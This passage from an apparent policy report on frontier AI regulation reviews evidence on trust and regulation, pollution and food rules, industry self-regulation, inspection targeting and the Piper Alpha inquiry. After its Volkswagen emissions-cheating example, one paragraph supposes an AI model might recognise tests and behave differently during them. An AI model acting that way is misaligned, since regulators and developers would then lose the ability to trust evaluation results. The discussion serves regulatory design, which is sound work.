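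If frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, as some people expect, it falls under the model's large-harm case, which supports strict control over who may develop it. However, the officials in the model face a whole population of strangers and cannot tell civic people from uncivic ones. A regulator overseeing a handful of AI developers can investigate each of them, which weakens the case for treating them all as dishonest.

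### What distrustful people ask for

Aghion and colleagues compared people within the same country, because comparing countries can't show that the distrustful people are the ones who want regulation. They allowed for age, gender, education and income, and used a ten-point scale running from the view that people should provide for themselves to the view that government should take more responsibility. Respondents who distrusted other people scored 0.16 points higher than those who trusted others, and respondents with no confidence in major companies scored 0.20 points higher than other respondents. These differences are small, but they are very unlikely to be due to chance because each comparison used more than 60,000 answers.

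On another question, people with no confidence in major companies were 0.39 points closer to the view that competition is harmful, while people who distrusted others in general were only 0.10 points closer. This suggests that polls about AI should ask about trust in AI companies specifically, because questions about general trust in people may miss much of the effect.

Respondents to a separate 2006 survey in 28 former communist countries said whether they agreed that a planned economy may sometimes be preferable to a market economy. Distrust of other people raised the probability of agreeing by 4 percentage points, about twice the effect of being unemployed. Distrust of foreign companies raised it by nearly 8 points. Distrust of the government raised it by about 3 points, which fits the prediction that people may want more control even from officials they don't trust.

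In *Trust and Regulation* (2009), Paolo Pinotti, an economist at the Bank of Italy, analysed survey answers from 32 European countries. Respondents placed themselves on a ten-point scale from giving firms more freedom to controlling them more effectively. Trusting people had about 15% lower odds of wanting more control than distrustful people in the same country. If half of the distrustful people in a country favour more control, about 46% of the trusting people do too.

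Pinotti also looked at trust in politicians, civil servants and the courts. None had a clear effect on the demand for control, while trust in other people still had one. Trust affected the views of the general public but not those of insiders, his term for bureaucrats, politicians and established firms.

Pinotti's result matters for frontier AI because insiders write the rules and have to follow them. If it holds there too, distrust could still shape AI laws through voters and public pressure, but studies of the public would be a poor guide to how officials and developers choose between kinds of rules. Insiders may respond to their own interests, or to specific things they know about each other that a question about trust in people doesn't measure.

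Trust had a stronger effect in poorer countries, where Pinotti expects businesses to do more unchecked harm. Among countries with similar incomes, the effect was stronger where governments were more effective and officials less corrupt. This qualifies the finding that people want regulation even from bad governments, because distrustful people's demand for it seems to depend partly on whether officials can regulate well. A public that doubts whether any agency understands frontier AI might likewise ask for less regulation than its distrust of the companies would suggest.

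### "Control firms more effectively"

A person who wants the state to control firms more effectively might mean more required measures, more inspections, larger fines or better-trained officials. All of these count equally as demand for control in Pinotti's data. The questions about government responsibility and planned economies are even broader.

The survey question closest to a prescriptive rule comes from the International Social Survey Program, which asked whether the government should control wages by law. According to Aghion and colleagues, about 92% of Russians, 78% of Spaniards and 60% of French people agreed, compared with less than half of people in Nordic and English-speaking countries. Support was higher in less trusting countries (R² = 0.33). Countries where more people wanted wage control also had more rigid employment rules (R² = 0.39).

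A wage set by law is a specific instruction to employers, so distrustful countries seem to favour at least one rule of this kind. But respondents to the survey couldn't choose other ways of dealing with low pay, such as making employers negotiate with their staff or publish what they pay. People who agreed may have wanted higher wages and chosen the only option they had.

Likewise, someone who agrees in a poll that the government should regulate AI companies could favour any of the four rules for protecting model weights described earlier. A large majority for regulation therefore wouldn't show that the public wants prescriptive rules, even if that majority were concentrated among people who distrust AI companies.

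### The end of communism

In the model, trust affects regulation and regulation also affects trust. The second effect is difficult to test because most outside factors that change regulation could also change trust directly. Aghion and colleagues therefore studied the former communist countries, where state control of business fell sharply around 1990. Trust was already low there. In 1990, Romanians were 32 percentage points more likely than Swedes to distrust other people.

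The model implies that deregulating business in such a society makes matters worse at first. Private firms appear, corrupt officials sell them permission to operate, and families learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. Suppose 40% of people are civic, and 80% of children take after their parents while the rest choose for themselves. All of those who choose become uncivic, so the civic share falls to 32% in the next generation and about 26% in the one after.

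Much of what happened next fits this account. In the 2006 survey, 81% of households in these countries said corruption had increased. Between 1990 and 2000, the share of people who thought taking a bribe could be justified rose 7.7 percentage points more there than in OECD countries, and hostility to competition also rose faster.

The evidence on trust itself is weaker. Distrust of civil servants rose by about 12.5 percentage points more in the transition countries than in OECD countries, but the relative rises in distrust of companies and of other people were small enough to be due to chance. Aghion and colleagues also looked at unemployment, economic decline and inequality, and found that these explained less of the change in attitudes towards regulation than the transition did. Still, so much changed in these countries at once that it is hard to attribute the results to any one cause.

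The Center for Growth and Opportunity, an American policy research centre, objects in *Regulation and Economic Opportunity* (2021) that Aghion and colleagues say distrust and regulation influence each other while relying purely on correlations across countries at one time. This overlooks their comparison of 1990 with 2000, but they do lack a test that cleanly separates the effect of distrust on regulation from the effect of regulation on distrust.

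The transition is also an awkward guide to AI policy. Some kinds of trust fell as these countries removed controls, but a government that regulates frontier AI for the first time would be adding them, usually with much less corrupt officials. The experience of the 1990s doesn't show whether that would raise or lower trust.

### Distrust as a hidden cause of bad results

Countries with more rules for starting a business tend to have larger unofficial economies and more pollution. Simeon Djankov and colleagues, who first compiled the data on these rules, took this as evidence that regulation benefits officials and established firms rather than the public.

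Pinotti (2012), in *Trust, Regulation and Market Failures*, argues that distrust mostly leads to regulation rather than the reverse, because people who worry about businesses doing harm demand more rules. Once he allows for trust, countries with heavier regulation no longer have worse results. He reaches the same conclusion by looking at differences in regulation that come from population size. Larger countries tend to have more entry rules, perhaps because the fixed cost of creating a rule is spread over more people. They aren't systematically more or less trusting, so these differences should have little to do with trust.

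This method is less reliable if population affects pollution or unofficial business other than through regulation. But the warning applies to any comparison between kinds of rules. Suppose governments impose prescriptive rules mainly on industries with a history of accidents and cover-ups. Those industries may still have more accidents than others even if the rules help, and a simple comparison would then make prescriptive rules look harmful. A fair test has to compare firms that were equally dangerous and equally distrusted before the rules were imposed.

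### The hidden costs of control

Distrust can also change how the distrusted party behaves. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) tested this in a laboratory game between a principal and an agent. The agent decides how much to do for the principal, who can first either impose a minimum or leave the choice open.

Most agents did less for principals who imposed a minimum than for those who didn't. If agents cared only about money, they would do as little as the principal allowed, and a minimum could only help the principal. When asked how they felt about the minimum, most of the agents who reacted badly said that they saw it as a signal of distrust. In the delegation model, the developer's bias stays the same whatever the regulator does, so the model leaves out this reaction.

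Control didn't always leave the principal worse off. Kosfeld and Falk found that the principal's earnings didn't consistently rise or fall as control tightened. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose six agents in ten would freely give the principal 30 points and the other four would give nothing, so the average is 18. Any minimum offends the generous agents, who then give only 15, or the minimum if it is higher.

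| Minimum | Each generous agent gives | Each selfish agent gives | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0 | 18 |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 11 |
| 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

A minimum of 5 is the worst choice here, because it offends the generous agents and gets little out of the selfish ones. A minimum of 20 works better than leaving the choice open. If AI developers reacted the same way, a government would do better to rely on their cooperation or impose a demanding standard than to set a token one.

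The effect of control on effort depends heavily on the setting. The economists Judd Kessler and Stephen Leider found in 2012 that when people cooperate on the basis of an informal agreement, a minimum that both sides have agreed to often does not reduce effort. Later experimenters reproduced the reduction in effort seen in earlier studies in a game with informal agreements, but found that it disappeared when the minimum applied to both parties. The effect seems to depend partly on whether one side imposes the minimum on the other.

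These results suggest some easy precautions for regulators. They could consult developers before setting a minimum standard, and they could accept binding duties of their own, such as deadlines for decisions and penalties for leaking confidential reports. Neither precaution requires a weaker standard, but letting developers negotiate the standard also gives them a chance to weaken it.

Laboratory games with small sums of money can show that people resent control, but the results may not apply to companies. An AI developer has shareholders, competitors and lawyers, and its board may have little goodwill towards the regulator to lose. A company that takes only the precautions the law requires won't reduce them because it resents being controlled.

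The effect is more plausible where a regulator depends on individual employees to volunteer information. Engineers who feel that officials treat them as suspects may still follow every written security measure, but stop mentioning a strange test result or a break-in that nearly succeeded. The regulator can't easily punish this, because it doesn't know what they are withholding. Any hidden harm from prescriptive rules would therefore mainly be a loss of candour. A process-based rule could have the same effect if officials enforced it in a hostile way, since the experiments studied what happens when a minimum is imposed, not a particular kind of rule.

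### Trust among regulators, firms and citizens

TiGRE, a research project funded by the European Union, studied trust among the people involved in regulation. *Why healthy distrust is an essential component of democracy*, an overview from CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, lists these as legislators, regulators, executive bodies, courts, intermediaries, regulated organisations and interest groups. The project also looked at how citizens and the media regard regulators. *Methodological report on the TiGRE project expert survey* (Bach, Gaspers and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team designed its survey of trust and distrust across countries and sectors. Koen Verhoest and Frédérique Six, who edited the collection on trust in regulatory regimes mentioned earlier, were on that team.

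According to the project's summary on CORDIS, regulatory regimes do not suffer from the low trust that people often report in governments. A survey of citizens in Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands and Norway likewise found that trust in regulatory agencies was fairly high on average and differed only slightly between food safety, finance and data protection.

This corrects the idea that regulators always work amid general distrust. But these six countries are prosperous democracies, several of them among the most trusting in the world, and their citizens have had decades to get used to food inspectors. Data protection is the closest of the three sectors to AI because its regulators also deal with large technology companies. A new AI agency would have no record of its own, and TiGRE's results can't show whether people would trust it as much as they trust older agencies.

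Survey answers from nine countries also show that high trust and high distrust in a regulatory agency can coexist. People who considered an agency trustworthy tended to trust it more, but how trustworthy they considered it had little or no connection with how much they distrusted it. This held across types of stakeholders, sectors and countries.

If the same is true of AI developers, a company that publishes excellent safety research could gain trust in its competence without removing the distrust that makes people want to check its claims. Some of that distrust may be healthy, as the title of the CORDIS overview suggests.

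TiGRE also used experiments. In one, reported in *What drives trust in regulatory agencies*, politicians, ministry and agency officials, interest groups and regulated organisations in six countries read short fictional descriptions of agencies. It tested whether trust depended on an agency's performance and on whether the agency belonged to a national government or to the EU. *Citizen perceptions of regulatory instruments and enforcement styles* draws on twelve focus groups, in which citizens discussed what makes a food safety regulator trustworthy and how they judged different ways of enforcing the rules. Both studies examine what affects trust, and neither tests whether distrust of a firm leads people to choose one kind of rule over another.

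### A survey that could tell the rules apart

The TiGRE team's fictional descriptions could be adapted to AI. A researcher might tell respondents that thieves have stolen a developer's model weights, and ask whether the law should require specific security measures, require a yearly test attack, require a risk analysis, or make the developer liable for the harm. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, would read that the developer reported the theft at once, and the other half that it hid the theft for six months. Comparing the two groups' answers would show whether a breach of trust increases demand for prescriptive rules or for another kind.

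The researcher could also tell half of each group that an independent auditor will have full access to the developer's systems. If learning that the developer hid the theft moves people towards rules that name specific security measures only when there is no auditor, they mainly want assurance, which verification could provide. If it has this effect even with an auditor, the preference for prescriptive rules is harder to change. The fine would have to be the same size in every description, because otherwise people who wanted to punish the developer might choose whichever rule sounded toughest.

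Surveying the public wouldn't be enough, because Pinotti found that trust works differently among insiders. Developers, regulators and auditors would also need to answer the same questions, and to give separate ratings of each other's competence, intentions and candour.

Developers' answers would need careful interpretation, because a company might ask for prescriptive rules because it distrusts the regulator and wants to limit officials' discretion, because it already takes the listed measures and its competitors don't, or because a list is easy to satisfy. The researcher could separate some of these motives by varying the description of the regulator. If the regulator has a record of fairness, a company that fears arbitrary officials should want prescriptive rules less, while one that wants an easy list should still prefer them.

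## Measured results of each kind of rule

Researchers need field studies to find out which rules work, because surveys can only show which rules people want. Many of the best field studies come from pollution control, where thousands of broadly similar factories operate under different laws and their releases can be measured.

### Compulsory plans for toxic chemicals

In the early 1980s, a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases emerged in Woburn, Massachusetts, and many residents blamed toxic contamination. According to *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006), environmental campaigners looked strong enough by the end of the decade to win a law banning or phasing out a broad range of toxic chemicals. Companies negotiated with the campaigners to avoid the bans, and in 1989 the state legislature unanimously passed a process-based law instead.

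The Toxics Use Reduction Act requires firms to analyse how toxic chemicals move through their plants, write a plan to use less of them, and report on the planning to the state. A state-authorised planner has to certify each plan. But firms don't have to carry out their plans, and the law sets no target for how much they must cut.

This history fits poorly with the idea that distrust leads to prescriptive rules. Public alarm created demand for bans, but the bans mattered mainly as a threat that made compulsory planning look attractive to the companies.

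Fourteen states adopted laws of this kind. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared plants that had to plan with plants that didn't, using records for just over 31,000 American factories. Plants under the planning laws cut the total weight of their toxic releases more than other plants did. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by using less of a chemical rather than treating the waste afterwards.

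Bennear measured how much each plant changed, which partly addresses Pinotti's concern about hidden causes, because a plant that has always been dirty doesn't distort a comparison of changes. But a state whose voters had recently turned against polluters might have seen larger cuts even without a planning law.

The result is encouraging because firms could have complied with the laws by filing plans and changing nothing, yet on average they released less. One plausible reason is that many managers had never looked closely at their use of chemicals, and found ways to save money when they did.

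If that is the reason, the effect should fade, because a plant can discover its obvious savings only once. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) warns that the effects of process-based rules may be hard to sustain, citing Bennear's study among others. Planning becomes a paperwork exercise for at least some firms, and managers find it harder to stay diligent after they have solved the easier problems. A law that made AI developers analyse their risks every year might achieve most of its benefit in the first few years, unless new models kept presenting new problems.

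Bennear's data also may not reflect actual pollution, because plants report their own releases to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of pollution-prevention plans, points out that closer monitoring could either raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. A plant that studies its chemicals carefully for the first time may find leaks it had overlooked, so its reported pollution would rise just as its real pollution began to fall. A plant that expects no checks could report a drop in pollution when there was none.

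The National Academies describe a study of risk planning for hazardous chemicals in which some smaller firms moved chemicals off-site to stay below the quantity at which the rules applied. Some of those chemicals ended up in unsafe storage, which increased the danger the rules were meant to reduce. An AI law that applied only to models above a certain size would give developers a similar reason to keep their models just below that size.

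### Hazard analysis in food

American regulators have also used process-based rules for food. Under Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), a company works out where contamination could enter its production, then monitors and controls those points. The government introduced HACCP rules for seafood in 1995, meat in 1996 and juice in 2001.

Food safety rules have measurable results, because laboratories can count bacteria on chicken samples and food poisoning is common. But the meat rule combined hazard analysis, which is process-based, with limits on salmonella, which are performance standards. Any fall in contamination after 1996 could have come from the analysis, the limits, or both together. To isolate the effect of the hazard analysis, researchers need plants that faced one requirement without the other.

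AI regulators could easily create the same problem. If a law introduces risk analysis, compulsory tests and new penalties on the same day, it may well work, but nobody will be able to tell which parts are worth keeping. Introducing the duties at different times, or for different developers, would make evaluation easier, but it would still be difficult because there are so few developers.

### Management systems that firms choose

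Many companies adopt environmental management systems without any law requiring them. Managers set goals, assign responsibilities, train staff and check progress. Coglianese and Nash reviewed studies comparing facilities that had such systems with facilities that didn't. Some of the results were:

| Facilities | How those with a management system compared |
|---|---|
| Car assembly plants | No better on toxic releases, hazardous waste or breaches of regulations |
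| British industrial sites | No fewer accidents or enforcement actions, but better record keeping and training |
| Pennsylvania factories | Managers reported larger cuts in air pollution, electricity use and solid waste |
| Electronics plants | Somewhat lower toxic emissions |
| American plants certified to ISO 14001, an international standard for these systems | Larger cuts in harmful air emissions and better compliance with the Clean Air Act |

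Coglianese and Nash judged that the weight of the evidence increasingly favoured the systems. The British result is still worrying, because box-ticking would produce the same pattern. The sites improved their records and training, which auditors can check most easily, but had as many accidents as before.

Companies that choose a management system may also differ from those that don't. Louisiana-Pacific, a wood products company, introduced one after the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took it to court over unlawful air pollution. One of its plants later found a way to recycle wood chips, which reduced waste and saved money. The system may have led to this improvement, but a company that has just been prosecuted has other reasons to clean up.

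Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that attempts to change how firms manage themselves can produce real improvements, but that these are unlikely to be large or reliable enough to be society's main protection. They were writing about pollution, which was already subject to conventional limits and technology requirements. Frontier AI regulators often have no such measures to fall back on. This strengthens the case for process-based rules, but also makes the unreliability of those rules more dangerous.

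### The chemical industry's own programme

Public distrust sometimes leads industries to adopt such systems collectively. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that citizens and governments saw as inherently unsafe, lacking self-control or unworthy of trust. The best-known code is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association started in 1989 in response to the industry's poor public image. Members have to identify what could cause an accident, write emergency plans, train their workers and tell nearby communities about the risks.

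When King and Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, it had no outside checks and no real penalties for members that ignored it. Their sample covered about 1,500 chemical companies. Lenox told The Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that they had allowed for differences in plant size and products. Members improved no faster than other firms and, if anything, improved more slowly.

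*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes two difficulties that an industry programme like this faces: adverse selection and free riding. Adverse selection may occur because the companies that pollute most have the most to gain from a membership that makes them look clean. Free riding may occur because each member benefits from the industry's better reputation whether or not it makes an effort, but pays the full cost of any effort it makes. King and Lenox conclude that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

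Responsible Care became stricter in 2003, when the association began requiring members to adopt management systems that included performance measures and to have outsiders certify those systems. The study therefore doesn't show how well the stricter programme worked. Its findings apply more closely to voluntary commitments by AI developers than to AI laws, because a trade association has little power over its members and may not want to use it.

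In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial facilities that had committed to policing their own compliance with environmental law. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if the facilities had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through.

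The finding about threats can be reconciled with King and Lenox, although the two seem to conflict. A firm that signs up right after an official threatens it may just want to end the threat, but it has a lasting reason to keep its word if it knows regulators are watching the whole industry. The finding about past records is a bigger problem for self-policing, because a regulator is most likely to want reform from the firms that are least likely to deliver it.

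### Passing the test without solving the problem

A regulator that doubts a firm's internal processes can measure results instead. This works well if the measurement captures what the regulator cares about, but the firm also learns exactly what it has to do to look good.

Volkswagen designed its diesel cars to cheat an American emissions test. American law limited how much nitrogen oxide a car could emit, and officials used a standard laboratory test to check compliance. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected the test from clues such as a steering wheel that didn't move. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. The company sold nearly half a million of these cars in the United States. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the discrepancy by attaching measuring equipment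 to cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

The limit was reasonable, and cars that really met it would have polluted less. The weakness was that the test was predictable and a computer could detect its conditions. A prescriptive rule might not have prevented the fraud either, since the cars had emission controls and an inspector would have found them in place. Unannounced road tests would have made cheating much harder.

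AI testing has a more serious version of the same weakness. Volkswagen needed engineers willing to write the software, and any of them could have reported it. An AI model might learn to recognise tests and behave differently in them without anyone at the company intending it, so a regulator could not rely on an honest developer to notice. Evidence from ordinary use would help, as it did with the cars. But some of the behaviour that worries regulators, such as helping to build a weapon, may be so rare in ordinary use that only a test would reveal it.

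Most gaming of performance standards is less blatant. The National Academies compare it to "teaching to the test", because the firm satisfies the measure without addressing the problem behind it. They also note that organisations often massage or invent data when they collect the figures they are judged on. One remedy is for regulators to track several measures that the rule doesn't mention, since a firm manipulating the official figure may not think to manipulate the others.

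Standards can also fail when nobody cheats. Manufacturers met the American requirement for packaging that children can't open, but some of the packages were also very hard for adults to open. New Zealand's performance standards for buildings were so vague that officials struggled to tell whether a building met them, and enforcement broke down. A requirement that an AI model be "reasonably safe" could fail for the same reason.

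A very strict performance standard may leave firms little choice of method. When the EPA cut the permitted nitrogen oxide emissions from some engines by nearly 90% in 2007, most manufacturers had to install catalytic converters, because nothing else available at the time could meet the limit. The standard worked like a prescriptive rule, at least until someone invented an alternative. The same would happen if only one known technique could keep an AI model's failure rate below the level a regulator had set.

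### More inspections in India

India has strict limits on industrial pollution, but many plants exceed them. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with an Indian environmental regulator to test whether more frequent inspections would help. They raised inspections of randomly chosen plants to the prescribed minimum, roughly doubling the rate. They also assigned the extra visits at random, so officials couldn't choose where to send them.

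The plants that received extra inspections complied only slightly better than the others. Duflo and colleagues suspected that the additional inspectors were going to the wrong plants, because inspectors found fewer extreme violators on the random visits than on the visits officials had chosen.

The experiment had both added inspections and removed the regulator's discretion over where they went. To separate the effects, Duflo and colleagues built a model of a regulator that has an imperfect signal of how much each plant pollutes and sends inspectors where it expects them to reduce pollution most. They used the experiment to estimate the model's main quantities. The regulator targeted its own inspections aggressively. Half of the plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while those that officials expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten.

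In Duflo and colleagues' model, inspections that the regulator targets reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Yet they also found that the regulator's information about pollution was poor. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose one plant in ten is extremely dirty, and that an inspection there prevents 20 tonnes of pollution while an inspection anywhere else prevents none. Random inspections then prevent 2 tonnes each on average. If the regulator's information leads it to an extremely dirty plant 30% of the time, its inspections prevent 6 tonnes each on average, three times as much, even though 70% of them prevent nothing. With perfect information, each inspection would prevent 20 tonnes.

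The threefold difference comes from a simulation that assumes officials choose inspections to reduce pollution. If an agency's officials mainly wanted bribes, discretion would be less valuable and could be harmful. But in the experiment itself, officials found more extreme violators than random selection did, so their choices reflected at least some useful information.

In this study the regulator had the discretion, and the plants were under emission limits, an outcome-based rule, throughout. The study therefore doesn't show how much discretion firms should have, but it is relevant to what a legislature should do if it distrusts its own agency. A fixed quota of inspections makes a lazy or corrupt agency do some work, but it also sends a competent one to many plants where there is little to find.

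A frontier AI regulator would oversee few companies, but it would still have to decide which models, test results and security logs to examine at each. A fixed checklist could waste its time in the same way. The Indian results also suggest that it should invest in better information before adding more visits. An earlier experiment by the same researchers tried to improve the Indian regulator's information by changing how private auditors worked.

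### Too few catastrophes to count

Pollution is convenient to study because factories produce it every day. Explosions, sinking oil platforms and major pipeline ruptures are much rarer. The National Academies explain that it is inherently difficult to assess how well rules prevent such events, because the events would be uncommon even without the rules.

Someone who compares two countries' records of rare catastrophes could easily recommend the wrong rules. Suppose each country has 20 hazardous facilities, and each facility has a 1% chance of a catastrophe every year under the first country's rules and a 0.5% chance under the second's. Over ten years, we should expect two catastrophes in the first country and one in the second. But there is about a 39% chance that the first country will have no more catastrophes than the second.

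The numbers are even smaller for frontier AI. With five developers and the same annual risks, there would be an average of 0.5 catastrophes in ten years under the worse rules and 0.25 under the better ones. The probability of no catastrophe in that time would be about 61% under the worse rules and 78% under the better ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need more than 4,500 company-years of experience under each set of rules, which would take five developers more than 900 years.

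These calculations assume that the risk stays constant and that accidents at different companies are independent. Neither assumption is realistic for AI, which makes accident counts even less informative. Capabilities change every few months, so a clean record with last year's models is little evidence of how dangerous next year's will be. Developers also use similar methods, so one shared flaw could affect every company at the same time.

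So governments will have to choose rules for frontier AI without accident statistics that show which kind works best, which makes confident claims for any design hard to justify. The absence of a catastrophe doesn't prove that flexible rules are sufficient, as a developer might claim, or that a list of required measures has worked, as supporters of prescriptive rules might.

Regulators can instead count less serious events, such as thefts that nearly succeeded, failed safeguards or unauthorised actions by a model. These happen often enough to reveal trends, but they may not have the same causes as catastrophes. On oil platforms, according to the National Academies, reducing ordinary workplace injuries may do little about the conditions that lead to explosions. Similarly, an AI company could reduce the number of offensive answers its chatbot gives without making its most dangerous capabilities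 any safer. The National Academies committee warns of a "streetlight effect", in which regulators concentrate on what is easiest to measure.

Counts of near misses also depend on how honestly developers report them. A developer that reports every near miss will look worse than one that hides them. The pollution register has the same problem, but officials can measure emissions from a chimney, while a near miss inside a company may leave no trace that an outsider could find.

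Process-based rules are especially hard to evaluate because many firms already have some kind of management system, and only the improvement that the law adds should count as its effect. If a multinational company has followed similar rules in one country for years, a new law elsewhere may change very little. Several AI developers wrote safety frameworks before any law required them, so a statute that makes these frameworks compulsory could have high compliance on its first day without having changed anything.

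### Capable firms and skilled inspectors

Without accident counts, regulators can still learn from other agencies' practical difficulties. Since around 2000, the American pipeline safety agency has required process-based programmes for managing the condition of pipelines. Large operators generally liked the flexibility. But when the agency extended the requirement to local gas networks, including hundreds of small utilities, many of the small utilities complained that they had too few engineers to design such a programme. They preferred prescriptive rules that told them what to do. The agency eventually helped develop software to guide small operators through the planning.

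The small utilities wanted prescriptive rules because working out their own was expensive, and distrust had little to do with it. The expense matters less to the largest AI developers, which have plenty of technical staff, but it could matter more to a small company that builds a powerful model with limited money.

The pipeline agency also overestimated how quickly operators would develop expertise in modelling risk, and had to build up its own when their progress was slow. More recently it has added detail to the programmes, partly because of concerns about some operators' safety and partly because firms found the requirements ambiguous. GOBAREG predicted this shift from broad duties to specific ones, though here the regulator made the change openly rather than through accumulated guidance.

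The agency's inspectors were used to checklists and had to learn to judge whole risk programmes. It has struggled to recruit people with the necessary skills, partly because private companies pay more. Canada's energy regulator reported that a single audit of an operator's management systems could take nearly a year. An AI agency would compete for staff with some of the best-paying employers in the world, and many frontier models would be surpassed before a year-long audit was finished.

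Coglianese served on the National Academies' committee, and Thomas Menzies directed its staff. In The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, they conclude from such cases that process-based rules will achieve less than their supporters hope if firms can't analyse their risks well or the regulator can't audit and enforce, and nobody can correct these weaknesses. A government without a capable AI agency would therefore have to build one before relying heavily on such rules, or begin with simpler duties that its existing staff could check.

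### Sanctions and the missing measure of trust

Firms also need a reason to take planning seriously. Robert Kagan and his colleagues studied pulp and paper mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They classified the mills' managers on a range from "true believers", who looked for ways to go beyond the law, to "environmental laggards", who resisted even their basic legal duties. A planning rule gives true believers a useful structure, but laggards will treat it as paperwork. Credible sanctions matter most for laggards and for the reluctant compliers between these extremes.

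The best evidence for sanctions here is indirect. King and Lenox found that a programme without sanctions failed, but they had no otherwise identical programme with sanctions to compare it with. Bennear found improvements under laws that required firms to make plans but not to carry them out. A reasonable reading is that firms need some outside pressure to do the analysis, and stronger pressure when acting on it costs money. For AI developers, precautions that delay a release could be very expensive, so a duty to write a plan would probably achieve less than it did in the states Bennear studied.

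Almost none of this research measured trust. Bennear compared releases, King and Lenox compared companies' environmental improvement, and Short and Toffel used past compliance, which is a reason to trust a company but not a measure of trust. According to the National Academies, the British and Norwegian offshore regulators strongly believe that their process-based rules depend on trust among regulators, companies and workers. These regulators have long experience, but nobody has tested their belief by comparing similar regimes with high and low trust.

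The Indian study may come closest to measuring distrust. Officials there inspected plants they suspected, and even with poor information they found more of the worst polluters than random inspections did. Their distrust of individual firms changed how often they checked those firms, while the emission limits stayed the same for everyone.

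## Case histories of regulators after a breach of trust

Disasters are another source of evidence about distrust, because official inquiries record who failed and how, and the laws that follow show how the government responded. In each of the five cases below, from offshore oil, house building, banking and aviation, people lost confidence in the regulator as well as in the companies it oversaw.

### Piper Alpha

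In July 1988, explosions and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform operated by Occidental Petroleum in the British North Sea, and killed 167 men. Britain's offshore rules at the time were prescriptive. Oil & Gas Journal's *SAFETY MANAGEMENT CHANGING IN U.K. NORTH SEA* (1991) describes them as rigid regulations that applied equally to every installation and that officials enforced by inspection.

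Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster, and the energy secretary, John Wakeham, summarised its findings to Parliament in November 1990 (Hansard, 1990). The disaster began with an explosion in the gas compression module, but Cullen traced it to poor communication and weak management. Occidental's senior managers had been too easily satisfied that the platform was safe. The company's permit-to-work system, through which each shift should have learned what was out of service, had also broken down in a 1987 accident that killed a worker. The government had prosecuted Occidental for that accident, and the company had paid a fine.

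Cullen also criticised the inspectors, calling their visits "superficial to the point of being of little use as a test of safety", according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). Frank Dobson, speaking for the opposition, told Parliament that the Department of Energy had employed eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations. Wakeham replied that there were now 60 inspectors, twice as many as in 1980, and that Cullen had found no evidence of the department putting production before safety. The inquiry therefore damaged trust in the competence of the company and the regulator more than trust in the regulator's intentions.

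Cullen made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that every operator should have to submit a safety case for each of its installations. Each safety case had to cover the company's safety management, its control of major hazards, and the crew's refuge and means of escape. Operators would audit their own safety management, and the regulator would review those audits. Cullen also wanted new regulations that mostly set goals, with detailed rules where necessary. The government accepted these recommendations and moved offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which already regulated workplaces on land. From the end of November 1995, it was illegal to operate an installation without a safety case that HSE had accepted.

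After a disaster under prescriptive rules, Britain moved to process-based ones. It also verified more, by having officials audit the companies' management, and delegated less, by making operators wait for acceptance. One explanation is that prescriptive rules rely on officials who know what to require and can check it, and Cullen had just concluded that Britain's offshore inspections achieved little. If Britain had required more measures instead, the same kind of inspector would have had to check them.

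Distrust may not be the only reason for the move to rules that set goals, since an official committee under J. H. Burgoyne had recommended them in 1980, before the disaster. Dobson said that ministers had done almost nothing about the recommendation. The disaster increased political support for the experts' proposal.

Prescription did not disappear either. In 1989, before Cullen had reported, the government required operators to fit emergency valves on their pipelines. Hansard (1996) records that it had made four new sets of offshore regulations by March 1996. In HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), managers' most common worry about the new regime was that prescription would return, mainly through new regulations on fire, explosion and emergencies.

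For that evaluation, researchers from Aberdeen University interviewed managers at 21 companies. Nine companies said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, and ten of the other twelve named the Cullen Report as the main influence. Most respondents thought that changes in attitudes, procedures and management mattered more than the new equipment. HSE also reported evidence that risk had fallen substantially, but it relied on risk figures from a limited number of safety cases. Operators had written these to win HSE's acceptance, so the figures are weaker evidence than a fall in accidents would be.

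Charles Woolfson, a critic of the industry, argued that oil companies dismissed any regulation with specific targets as old-fashioned and prescriptive, and used the language of goal-setting to keep wide discretion. If he is right, Britain's choice of goal-setting partly reflected the industry's bargaining power. People could suspect the same of frontier AI developers, who can argue, often correctly, that specific rules will soon be out of date.

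### Deepwater Horizon

The United States faced a similar choice after April 2010, when a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. According to Offshore Engineer, American offshore rules had typically been more prescriptive than those in the North Sea. The regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had tried since the 1990s to make safety management systems compulsory, but the industry resisted and the systems stayed voluntary.

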